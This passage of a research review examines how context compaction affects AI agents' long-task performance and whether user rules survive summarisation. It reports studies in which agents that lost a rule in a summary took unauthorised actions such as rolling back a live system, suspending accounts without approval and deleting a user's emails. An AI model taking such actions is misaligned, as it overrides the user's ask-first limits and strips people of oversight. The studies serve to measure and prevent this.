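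If forgetting made failure more likely as a task went on, agents would do relatively well on short tasks and then fail quickly on long ones. The 80% horizon would then be a larger share of the 50% horizon than it would be under constant risk. For example, if the risk per minute grew in proportion to the time already worked, the ratio would be 0.57. The observed share is smaller than constant risk predicts, so the short 80% horizons aren't evidence that agents lose track of long tasks.

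Ord dropped the constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton that let the risk rise or fall over time, using the curve S(t) = e^(−(t/a)^k), where a sets the timescale. A k of one means constant risk, and a lower k means falling risk. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI models clustered around 0.6, which implies a ratio of 0.15, close to most of the ratios in the table.

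However, METR's curve could have this shape even if the risk never fell within any task. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but half the tasks are hard, with a 50% horizon of one hour, and half are easy, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Across the whole set, the agent's 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and the long tasks the agent completes are mostly easy ones. Real tasks also vary a lot in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon every time and another third never. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that because tasks can vary in this way, a time-horizon curve can never rule out a risk that rises within each task.

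Zhao used repeated runs to test whether the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. If it does, two runs both succeed as often as a single run would on a task twice as long with the same constant risk. If the risk rises, the equivalent single task is less than twice as long. In METR's older task suite, Zhao found evidence of rising risk for all five leading models. In the newer suite, that evidence disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human completion times. Even if risk does rise, memory may not be the cause, since errors may compound or longer tasks may be harder for AI than human working time suggests.

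Some of the mismatch comes from how METR fits its curve. In a list of limitations published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and says the method does not estimate it independently of the 50% figure. Mistakes on very easy tasks can therefore distort both. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as though it had solved every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. So a large part of this model's unusually low ratio of 80% to 50% horizon comes from failures on tasks that are probably too short to fill a context window.

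The task lengths are also uncertain. According to METR (2026), people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks in the current suite that should take eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. When METR tried to correct for errors in task length, the horizons for Opus 4.6 became 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17 instead of 0.10. METR stressed that this correction is itself very uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, which METR's curve doesn't allow for.

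The 80% horizon is particularly sensitive to how analysts treat differences in task difficulty. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss estimated an 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on a randomly chosen task. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar analysis had given recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Because these estimates disagree so much, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is a poor way to detect any single cause of failure.

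METR scores each run only as a success or a failure, so its curves also don't show whether the context window filled along the way. To isolate the effect of memory, an experiment would have to hold the model and tasks fixed and change only how much the agent can retain.

### What limits length once an agent can compact

If a harness can compact its context and the summaries stay small, a finite context window does not by itself limit how long an agent can run. The window's size determines how often the agent has to compact, and each compaction risks losing information. How far the agent gets before a loss does lasting damage also depends on how much each compaction loses and whether the agent can recover it.

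Suppose each compaction has a 20% chance of losing something the agent needs, and the agent recovers three quarters of these losses in time. Then 5% of compactions do lasting damage, and the first of these comes, on average, at the twentieth compaction. With the 160,000-token threshold, that is after about 2.9 million tokens of new work. Halving the chance of a loss or raising the threshold to 305,000 tokens would double this to about 5.8 million. If the agent recovered every loss in time, the run would go on until the agent finished, asked a question or reached a cap.

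Lasting damage may not end the run, though. An agent that has lost a fact it needs will probably get stuck or produce work that fails a test, but one that has lost a constraint can still complete the task. Better recovery of facts could therefore lengthen runs without making agents better at following their instructions.

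## Experiments on whether agents can finish after losing their context

Several experiments from 2026 shorten or remove an agent's history, unlike METR's tests, and measure how often the agent still finishes. An agent with its full history is an imperfect baseline, though, because a long context also harms performance.

### Context rot

Context rot can be severe. In a 2025 study by Du and colleagues, cited in Chen and colleagues' work on the Slipstream system, accuracy fell by 14–85% as the context grew, even though the relevant information was still there. Most tests of context rot give a model one long input and ask a question about it, whereas an agent works from a context that it largely wrote itself and that includes failed attempts.

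*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, summarises a 2025 test of web agents. Their success rates reached 40–50% on short tasks but fell below 10% when the same tasks were placed within a longer interaction history. The relevant information was still in the context window. The agents failed mainly because they lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how context rot ends a run. They gave four open models three sets of search questions and allowed up to 100 steps per question. The models had context windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens but often stopped long before filling them. In some runs the model gave up, and in others it gave a wrong answer that it had described as uncertain in its reasoning. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions,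 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these two ways.

Hard questions also lead to long runs, so context length may not be the cause of early stops. But early stops were common even among failures on questions that the same model usually answered correctly. Among runs of similar length, early stops were generally more frequent when more steps had been fruitless. Prompting GLM-4.7 to keep searching only lowered the rate from 58.2% to 57.8%.

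Summarising the history worked much better. When the harness compacted at 32,000 tokens, the share of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs that stopped early fell by 57 percentage points to 1.4%. Accuracy rose from 33.8% to 49.0%, and the average number of tool calls rose from 28 to 63. However, 41.6% of runs now reached the 100-step limit without an answer, which none had done before. The long context had been making the agent stop early, and shortening it made the agent work longer, but most of the runs that no longer stopped early still failed.

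*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that compressing an agent's history can also make its success rate fall faster as tasks get longer. It compared agents on tasks of increasing length, from 2 to 32 on the study's scale, with their natural history, a compressed history or a history padded with extra text. Each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about 36% with the natural history, 33% with the padded one and 50% with the compressed one. At these rates, an agent that succeeded on 90% of the shortest tasks would succeed on 61% of the longest with its natural history and 36% with a compressed one. Padding lowered success overall, but the rate of decline was not significantly different from that with the natural history. The study concludes that the number of dependent steps drives the decline, rather than the length of the context.

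The two studies used different tasks, which may explain why compression helped in one and hurt in the other. A search agent's history includes many failed searches, and removing them may help it try new approaches. In tasks where each step depends on earlier results, shortening the history can remove information the agent needs.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much damage a single compaction does. (This is a different team from the one behind Slipstream.) They built each test as follows:

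1. They ran an agent three times on each candidate task and kept 200 tasks that it had solved every time. These were 79 web-search questions, 96 software-engineering tasks and 25 workspace tasks involving files and tools.
2. For each task, they took one successful run and cut it after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions.
3. A model under test condensed everything before the cut to about 10% of its length. The system prompt and the task instruction stayed word for word.
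4. The agent continued from the point of the cut with the summary in place of its history. It could take only as many actions as the original run had left.

Twelve models wrote summaries, and the agent continued three times from each summary. Claude Opus 4.8 always did the search and coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 Codex always did the workspace tasks. The agent had previously solved every task three times out of three, but it succeeded only 56.7% of the time on average when continuing from a summary. The success rate was highest with summaries by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%) and lowest with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%). Averaged over the twelve models, it was 74% on coding, 43% on search and 32% on workspace tasks.

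A month earlier, Salle and colleagues reported a much milder effect. They ran frontier models in OpenCode with compaction thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, using ProgramBench, PostTrainBench and PaperBench, where an agent has to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch. The threshold had no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 and above, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly flat.

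Salle and colleagues found no measurable effect, but they could have missed a moderate one because they used only three papers, two programs and six model-training tasks, with two runs per task in each condition. This risk is greatest on PostTrainBench, where scores varied too much to support a conclusion. The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid submission. Compacting early reduces context rot, but that benefit may also have been cancelled out by the added chance of losing information. The highest threshold tested was only 38% of a million-token window, so the experiment doesn't show how these models perform when they compact at 90%.

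The drop for GPT-5.3-Codex may be due more to the model than to the number of compactions. Its scores began to decline at about eight compactions per run, while GPT-5.4 showed no decline even at 16 or more. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries and more easily work out where they left off, or that models with million-token windows had more training on continuing after compaction. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

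### Why the results differ

Some models keep even less of their history than the 10% allowed in CompAct-Bench. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, found that four older open models summarised 98,000 tokens in about 3,000, or 3%. Cursor's Composer shortened its history to about 1% in the Doom example. CompAct-Bench is unusual because it starts with so little text. At the earliest cut, the average coding history was only 2,300 tokens long, so the summary had room for roughly 230. A product would not normally compact a history that short. By contrast, the models in Salle and colleagues' experiment had at least 160,000 tokens of context and no fixed length for the summary.

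To hit the 10% target, CompAct-Bench also had each model revise its summary repeatedly. This took an average of 4.6 to 11.8 calls, depending on the model, whereas ordinary compaction uses one. During the first phase, the model saw only its latest draft, so it could not recover details that the draft had left out. A later phase gave the model the full history again, which let it restore some of them. CompAct-Bench was easier than Salle and colleagues' test in one respect, because it kept the task instruction in full, whereas their summaries replaced it.

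The limit on actions probably matters more. Suppose the original run took 20 actions and the cut came after ten. If the agent now spends three actions rereading files and needs nine more to finish, it fails two actions short of solving the task. In each of the three task types, over 91% of the failed continuations ended because the agent ran out of actions. Salle and colleagues' agents had ten hours for PaperBench and six for ProgramBench, so they had time to repeat some work. The same loss of memory could therefore cause a failure in CompAct-Bench but only a longer run in Salle and colleagues' experiment.

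Some of those failures might have happened even with the full history, because an agent's successful runs on the same task can differ a lot in length. When the CompAct-Bench agent restarted coding tasks from the original code, it solved 35.5% of them with only half the actions of the earlier successful run. If some attempts are that much shorter, others are presumably longer and would exceed the limit even without compaction. The main comparison has no control in which the agent keeps its full history under the same limit. The fall from 100% to 56.7% therefore probably overstates the damage from compaction, but it is unclear by how much.

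The third difference is how much of the agent's progress survives outside its context. In PaperBench, ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, the agent's code and results stay on disk. Much of CompAct-Bench consists of web searches, and what the agent learns from them exists only in its history.

### Continuing from files without any history

CompAct-Bench tested this by removing the summary as well. The agent got the task instruction and the files as they were when the context was cut, but no account of the earlier work. For coding tasks, it also ran a version of the test that started from the original code. The action limit was the same in every case.

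| Success after the cut | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: original code, no history | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding: saved files, no history | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding: saved files and summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Search: no history | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search: summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

When agents continued from a summary, coding agents did better if the cut came later, and search agents did worse. The coding agent had already edited the code in 88% of tasks by the 75% cut, compared with 30% by the 25% cut, and 41% of the successful continuations from the 75% cut needed at most two more actions. A search agent cut off later has more evidence to lose and fewer actions left to find it again.

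With no history, coding agents still finished 72% of tasks from the 75% cut. An agent can often work out what remains by reading the code and running the tests. The summary raised this to 86%, presumably because it included information missing from the files, such as approaches the agent had already rejected. At the 25% cut, the summary made little difference, and the small drop in the table is probably noise. Search agents gained 26 to 27 points from the summary at every cut, but they still solved only about a third of the late-cut questions.

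The researchers cut each task at only one point, so the trends across cuts come from different tasks, but they balanced the groups by the length of the original runs. The trends also held for most models. All twelve had their best coding result at the 75% cut, and eleven did worse on search at 75% than at 25%.

Compaction also does more harm when a task requires more of the old text. In work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Salle and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. A short summary can preserve a few leads for a search, but not thousands of lines that all matter.

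### Repeated work and delayed stopping

Losing context can make an agent less successful even when it can look the information up again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested MiniMax-M3 on 147 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where an agent can retrieve anything it has seen as often as it needs to. The agent's context was compacted at limits from 16,000 down to 2,000 tokens. As the limit shrank, the agent succeeded less often, and there were more tasks that it solved in one run and failed in another.

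At limits of 4,000 tokens and above, deleting the oldest text worked as well as summarising or slightly better. Min and colleagues suggest that the agent needs to see its latest actions and their results to know where it is in the task, and that a summary makes this less clear. At 2,000 tokens, summarising did far better, with a success rate of 72.8% against 42.2% for deletion. Thresholds in products are many times higher, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

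Min and colleagues also tested whether an agent stopped when it should. They took runs with at least one compaction, returned to the final decision and sampled ten possible next actions. The agent stopped in 66.6% of samples when it had its full history, but in only 44.6% when it had a summary at the 2,000-token limit. In the other samples, it kept working or gave an answer that the task hadn't asked for.

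*T1* (2026), a report on training agents for command-line tasks, describes a fault in a training run that produced similar behaviour. The harness asked for summaries that were too long for the context budget, so 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed and the harness kept only a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated finished work, the average number of steps rose from 22 to 30, and more runs reached their time limits. This was not a planned experiment, but it shows that losing context can lengthen a run.

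CompAct-Bench offers a possible explanation. Among failed continuations, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat completed work if the summary had left out an important fact. Other summaries presented an unconfirmed guess as fact, an error that appeared in 57% of the failures that ended before the action limit and 46% of those that reached it. These figures cover only failed continuations, so they don't measure how often agents succeeded despite the same errors.

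Many compaction errors show up quickly. In the Slipstream study, Chen and colleagues let the agent continue with its original history while another process wrote the summary, then checked the summary against what the agent had done in the meantime. In browsing tasks, 97% of errors first affected the agent's behaviour at its next step. In coding tasks, 88% did so within three steps. About 90% of the failures they traced to compaction came from omissions. In one search task, the agent had three candidate names and had partly verified the right one, but the summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to the correct name.

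Checking summaries in this way raised the accuracy of two fairly small open models by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. The method is best at detecting lost information that the agent is about to need. Like RECAP's training signal, it could easily miss a lost instruction that matters only much later.

### Comparing methods

Salle and colleagues compared five ways of compacting at a threshold of 160,000 tokens. The table gives their approximate PaperBench scores.

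| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-summarisation | baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Self-summarisation with old tool outputs cleared | near baseline | near baseline | near baseline |
| Self-summarisation with the full history saved to a file | near baseline | near baseline | 0.24 |
| Reasoning removed before summarising | no drop | 0.43 | no drop |
| Summary written by Claude Haiku 4.5 | near baseline | 0.43 | 0.18 |

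No method beat ordinary self-summarisation by more than the margin of error on any of the three benchmarks. On ProgramBench, the choice of method made no significant difference. The PaperBench figures come from only three papers, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

Having a smaller model write the summaries saves money, but it lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 16 points and GPT-5.3-Codex's by about 20. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss, and Salle and colleagues suggest this might be because Haiku, which wrote the summaries, also comes from Anthropic. The loss also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that summaries by GPT-5-nano, a small model, worked about as well as GPT-5's own on BrowseComp-Plus. A developer would have to test the particular pair of models on the intended work.

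Saving the full history to a file didn't help any of the three models and may have hurt GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the agent could in principle look up anything the compaction summary left out. One likely reason is that the agent treats the summary as complete and doesn't open the file. Reading a long log also uses up the space that compaction has just freed.

Clearing old tool outputs did about as well as self-summarisation alone, which fits earlier work. Salle and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lindenbauer and colleagues in which hiding old tool outputs matched summarisation on coding tasks at lower cost, though the runs were much shorter. They also cite Anthropic's report that clearing old tool results improved its score on an internal search test by 29%.

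On search tasks, Xia and colleagues found that the best method depended on the model. Qwen3.5 averaged 54.4% across the three question sets with no context management, 59.3% with summaries triggered by length, and 64.9% when it passed parts of the work to helper agents that returned only short results. GLM-4.7 averaged 60.4% with the same kind of summary, slightly more than with any other method, and 57.5% with helpers. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, GLM-4.7 did best when the harness kept the latest three steps intact and deleted older tool results. It scored 80.2% that way, compared with 74.4% with summaries, and needed fewer tool calls.

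Timing may also matter. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that if a harness waits until the window is nearly full, the agent works among stale and mistaken text for many steps. A harness that compacts at regular intervals may interrupt the agent mid-subtask. The paper proposes letting the model decide when to compact. Xia and colleagues tried something similar by compacting when the agent seemed to be struggling, but over the three question sets this did no better than compacting at a fixed length for either model.

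Even a single method can give different results on the same history. Cim and colleagues had each of four models summarise identical text ten times. With 96,000 tokens of input, the standard deviation of the summary's length ranged from 43% of the average for one model to 172% for another. The summaries also differed more in content when the input was longer. So an agent may fail because it happened to get a poor summary, and one run per task is weak evidence of how well a method works.

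### More compactions than the simple formula predicts

Salle and colleagues' counts suggest that the amount of new text an agent produces depends on the compaction threshold, though the formula in the previous section treats it as constant. At a threshold of 380,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex compacted between 0.7 and 2.0 times per run on average. At 160,000, the two GPT models compacted 15 and 28 times.

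Suppose, as before, that the agent starts with 10,000 tokens and each summary takes 5,000. A run that compacts k times at a threshold of 380,000 tokens produces at most 370,000 + 365,000k new tokens. At a threshold of 160,000, that many tokens would cause at most about 2.5(k + 1) compactions. The same limit applies to averages over many runs.

| Model | Average at 380,000 | Most the formula allows at 160,000 | Measured at 160,000 (95% range) |
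|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 4.9 (2.7–7.1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 15.1 (8.5–21.7) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.8 | 4.4 | 27.7 (10.7–44.7) |

Claude Opus 4.6 roughly fits the formula, but the GPT models compacted far more often than it allows. Longer summaries can't explain the gap, because even if each took 20,000 tokens, the limit for GPT-5.4 would rise only from 7.5 to 8.0. If the averages are accurate, GPT-5.4 produced at least twice as much new text at the lower threshold as at the higher one, and GPT-5.3-Codex at least six times as much.

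Salle and colleagues found that in the GPT-5.3-Codex runs with the most compactions on PaperBench, the agents spent most of their time rerunning the same tests and rereading files. A few very long runs account for much of the high average. GPT-5.4 may also have repeated work, but this is inferred from its compaction count.

It is also unclear whether compaction caused the repetition. An agent that forgets that a test has passed may run it again, but an agent that loops for another reason will also fill its context and trigger compaction more often. PaperBench's harness made loops more likely. Whenever an agent stopped calling tools, the harness sent it a message to take the next step, adding that it had plenty of time left, so an agent that thought it had finished had to find something else to do.

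The formula works much better when the agent can't create extra work. Cim and colleagues gave models a fixed series of documents and questions, and counted 15, 7, 3 and 2 compactions at thresholds of 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 96,000 tokens. The formula gives exactly these counts with 2,000-token summaries, a negligible starting prompt and 220,000 tokens of new text, a single value chosen to fit all four. This suggests that the formula goes wrong for the GPT models because the amount of work they did changed with the threshold.

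### Tests of notes and persistent memory

Anthropic reported a large benefit from file-based memory when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model played Slay the Spire, a deck-building game, with access to persistent files. According to the launch post, memory improved Fable 5's performance three times more than Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the game's final act three times more often.

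These ratios are hard to interpret because the post doesn't give the scores, the number of games or the measure of performance. The claim would fit a gain of 30 points compared with 10, or of 3 compared with 1. Fable 5 may also have reached the final act more often simply because it was better at the game. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists dozens of capability tests, but none on Slay the Spire.

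The same system card describes a case in which memory didn't help because Claude didn't check it. During internal use, Claude risked disrupting a meeting even though its memory contained a solution.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the newer model can carry out ambiguous engineering work for days. The page's benchmark table compares different models, not the same model with and without memory, so high scores on long tasks can't show how much of the improvement comes from notes and how much from a stronger model.

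CompAct-Bench comes closer to a controlled test of notes, although it wasn't designed as one. An agent that continues with only the task and the saved files is much like a new session without notes. Adding the summary is like giving that session a handover note while keeping the model, tasks, files and action limit the same. For coding, the summary added about 14 points at the 50% and 75% cuts and nothing at the 25% cut. For search, it added 26 to 27 points at every cut.

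Notes that an agent keeps as it works could do better or worse than the CompAct-Bench summary, which a model wrote at the moment of the cut with the whole history available. The agent has to guess earlier what will matter, but it can add details while they are fresh, and its notes can be longer than 10% of the history. The coding tasks were also short, averaging 8,800 tokens and 19 rounds. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* reports an average of 8 million tokens and 154 steps per problem for one model on a similar benchmark. The 8 million probably counts text again each time the model reread it, since the agent would otherwise have added 52,000 tokens per step. Even so, these runs had about eight times as many steps, which gives notes more chances to save work or, if they are wrong, to mislead the agent.

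Salle and colleagues ran a less direct test, in which agents had a file of their saved history, and found no benefit. A complete log is much harder to use than a page of selected notes, so this result is only weak evidence against notes files. It does show that giving an agent access to more of its past isn't enough to improve its work.

Apart from Anthropic's game, none of these experiments tests memory that carries lessons from one task to another. A good test would give the same agent a series of related tasks, with its memory either kept or erased between them and the same limits on time and tokens. It should also include wrong or outdated notes, like the one that misled Claude in Pokémon Red.

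## Experiments on which instructions survive compaction

An agent that follows a constraint such as "Ask me before you delete anything" goes back to the user even when most of its context window is unused. If the user gave that instruction only in the chat and a summary omits it, the agent no longer stops to ask. A harness can enforce the same check in software, as Claude Code does when it requests approval for each action, so that the check works even if the summary omits the instruction.

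### How agents behave once a rule is gone

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. (Slipstream and CompAct-Bench are separate works whose first authors are also called Chen.) Each test is one session. The agent first receives a rule, for example that it must not email anyone outside the company. Routine work then fills the context, and the harness compacts it. Finally, the user requests something the rule forbids and supplies every detail needed to do it, so that the agent has no reason to refuse for lack of information. The agent answers with a single tool call, and a program checks the call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field.

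Chen ran nine tasks three times each on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition. No model broke the rule while it was visible. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of episodes. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so a single compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. The violation rate after one compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Each model's figure comes from only 27 episodes, but the rate also rose in a larger run with five of the models, by 37 percentage points (95% range 31–43).

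Two follow-up tests suggest that the missing rule caused the violations. In the first, GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length did not cause the violations, at least at that modest size. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs, and adding the rule back to the same summary reduced the rate to 0%. In the second test, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The table gives the share of runs that broke the rule, with 15 runs per cell.

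| Summariser | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The table shows that how often agents broke the rule depended on both the summariser and the agent, although Chen attributes the failure to the summariser and not the agent. Averaged over agents, the rate was 60% with DeepSeek's summaries, 53% with Claude's and 9% with GLM's. But with DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule 93% of the time and Claude only 33%. Some agents evidently avoid a risky action even when nothing in the context forbids it.

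Chen forced the summaries to be short, so the 30% is not an estimate for products. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of rules survived and agents broke the rules in 7% of runs. With a limit of 15 words, 23% survived and agents broke the rules in 28% of runs. Cursor's 1,000-token summaries are longer than any of these, but they also condense histories many times the size of Chen's.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, 2026) studied rules that often require the agent to consult a person. In one task, the operator asks the agent to inspect a failed software release and prepare a rollback to the previous version. The agent must not carry out the rollback, and if a preliminary check fails, it must wait for the release owner. The check fails, and the agent then gets access to a tool that can perform the real rollback. When the summary included the rule, the model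 hy4-preview reported the failed check to the release owner and asked whether to go ahead, but when the summary left the rule out, the same model rolled back the live system.

Across ten such tasks and five models, agents took an unauthorised action in 62% of 250 runs when the summary omitted the rules, and in none when the rules stayed visible. On the four tasks with the highest rates, they did so in 87% of runs without the rules and 0% of runs with a summary that kept them.

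Ying and colleagues removed the rules deliberately, so their figures show how agents behave after rules are lost, not how often rules are lost. Their summaries were also worded in ways that encouraged action. In a content-moderation task, the agent was supposed to send its recommendation to the policy lead and wait, but the summary omitted this instruction and described the accounts as "ready for enforcement". hy4-preview still asked the policy lead to approve the suspensions, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended five accounts without asking. Across the ten tasks, the rate of unauthorised action ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for minimax-m2.7. How often an agent checks with a person therefore depends on the model as well as its instructions.

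Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether an ask-first rule survives ordinary model-written summaries. A reported case of an agent deleting its user's emails prompted the test. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to go through an inbox of 460 messages and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent only short messages such as "Keep going."

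None of the 20 runs had deleted anything before compaction. Wang and colleagues continued each run five times from its summary, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations: 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing from the summary (37%) and two of the 25 where it was present (8%). Chen found similar violation rates across several kinds of compacted context, 38% when the rule was missing and 0% when it had survived. The inbox result rests on only 20 summaries from one model, so the two studies' figures may be close by chance. Still, both suggest that losing a rule makes a violation much more likely but not certain.

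### Which rules are most at risk

Five of Chen's nine tasks use rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four use rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off audit logs. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the organisation's own rules and by 6 for the general safety norms. The models already had some reason from training to refuse dangerous requests, but they could learn about a spending limit only from the context.

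An ask-first rule is usually more like the spending limit. Deleting old newsletters is a good way to clean up an inbox, and only the user's instruction makes it wrong to do so without asking. A model could therefore score well on a safety test built around obviously harmful requests and still fail in this way.

The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule sits in the prompt. In a test with three models and the five organisation-specific tasks, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it came from a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool result. It had no effect when the same rule sat in a system message that the harness preserved. Keeping the oldest message intact also prevented violations, which suggests that harnesses like Inspect, which keeps the task instruction fixed, protect rules in the opening request, though not rules the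 user adds later.

Salle and colleagues studied which instructions from real users are lost in compaction, using 44 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between people and coding agents. They had a model extract the instructions that still applied just before a compaction, which gave 269 "constraints", a term they use more broadly than this report does because it includes requirements for the product. Another model call then checked whether the next summary stated or clearly implied each one.

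The summaries kept 81% of instructions overall. They lost only 6.2% of feature requirements (what to build), but 35.9% of process instructions (how to work) and 36.8% of scope exclusions (what to leave alone). A second judge from another model family was stricter, finding an overall loss of 24.5% instead of 19%, but it found the same contrast between features and the other two types. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from the code it has already written, but not an exclusion like "don't touch the login page", because an unchanged page looks the same whether or not anyone forbade changing it.

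Process instructions include requests to pause for review between phases, so the 35.9% is the nearest available estimate of how often real summaries lose an ask-first rule. The estimate is loose because the category has only 39 instructions and also includes requests to proceed autonomously. An agent that loses a request to proceed autonomously might ask more questions and stop sooner.

### Why one study found 81% and another 17%

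Wang and colleagues also measured survival on a larger scale and found a much lower rate than in the inbox test. They wrote 15 rules, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and inserted them into long histories. On average, 17% of the rules survived compaction.

That average covers eight compaction methods with very different results. Two of them don't have a language model write a summary. One keeps the latest five turns and the other deletes individual tokens, and both lost practically every rule. The open models that wrote summaries kept 9% of rules on average, and GPT-5.4-mini kept 50%. GPT-5.4-mini's result depended heavily on the prompt and the type of history. With the prompt that OpenClaw uses, which has a section for constraints, it kept 98% of rules in research histories and 7% in chat histories.

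| Test | Source of the rules | Summariser | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues, all types | Users of a coding agent | Models in the users' Claude Code sessions | 81% |
| Salle and colleagues, scope exclusions | Users of a coding agent | Models in the users' Claude Code sessions | 63% |
| Wang and colleagues, natural rules | GitHub issues | Three open models | 21–29% |
| Wang and colleagues, inserted rules | Written for the test | Three open models | 0–36% |
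| Wang and colleagues, inserted rules, longer histories | Written for the test | GPT-5.4-mini | 7–98% |

Several features of the main test made rules easy to lose. Each rule appeared once, in the first user message, about 100,000 tokens before the request for a summary. The summaries also averaged less than 1% of the length of the history. Rules survived more often when Wang and colleagues moved them closer to the end. In histories of tool-using agents, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of rules placed at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Retention on these histories reached about 90% when they were only 10,000 tokens long.

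The chat histories were also artificial. Wang and colleagues made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a rule from the first conversation had little to do with the last, and a summariser might reasonably treat the rule as out of date. But this can't explain all of the loss, because the open models still kept no more than 20% in research histories that weren't joined this way.

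The test on 126 constraints from GitHub issues is more realistic, because the agents had those constraints in their context while they worked. Most are negative instructions, so the best comparison is with the scope exclusions in Salle and colleagues' sessions. This comparison narrows the gap between the two studies from 81% against 17% to 63% against 21–29%. The rest of the gap may come from Wang and colleagues' smaller models and shorter summaries, and partly from their judges, which they told to be strict and to count a rule only if the summary stated it as an instruction. Salle and colleagues' rates come from real sessions and are probably the better guide for a current leading model in a coding product, although the study checked only one summary after each set of instructions.

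### Repeated losses

ProgramBench's three rules forbid copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work that isn't original. Salle and colleagues found that more of these rules went missing from the summaries over repeated compactions, although the summary prompt had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. On average, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

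Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, ran a similar test on safety rules from 20 real agent configuration files. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress the text by half five times, using the prompt from Claude Code's compaction command. The compressed text retained 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five.

The last column of the table gives the compounding-loss model's predictions, calculated from the loss at the first compaction. The model assumes a constant survival rate and no recovery.

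| Test | Number of compactions | Rules kept | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 1 | 69% | – |
| ProgramBench | 10 | 36% | 3% |
| ProgramBench | 15 | 20% | 0.4% |
| Configuration files | 1 | 53% | – |
| Configuration files | 5 | 10% | 4% |

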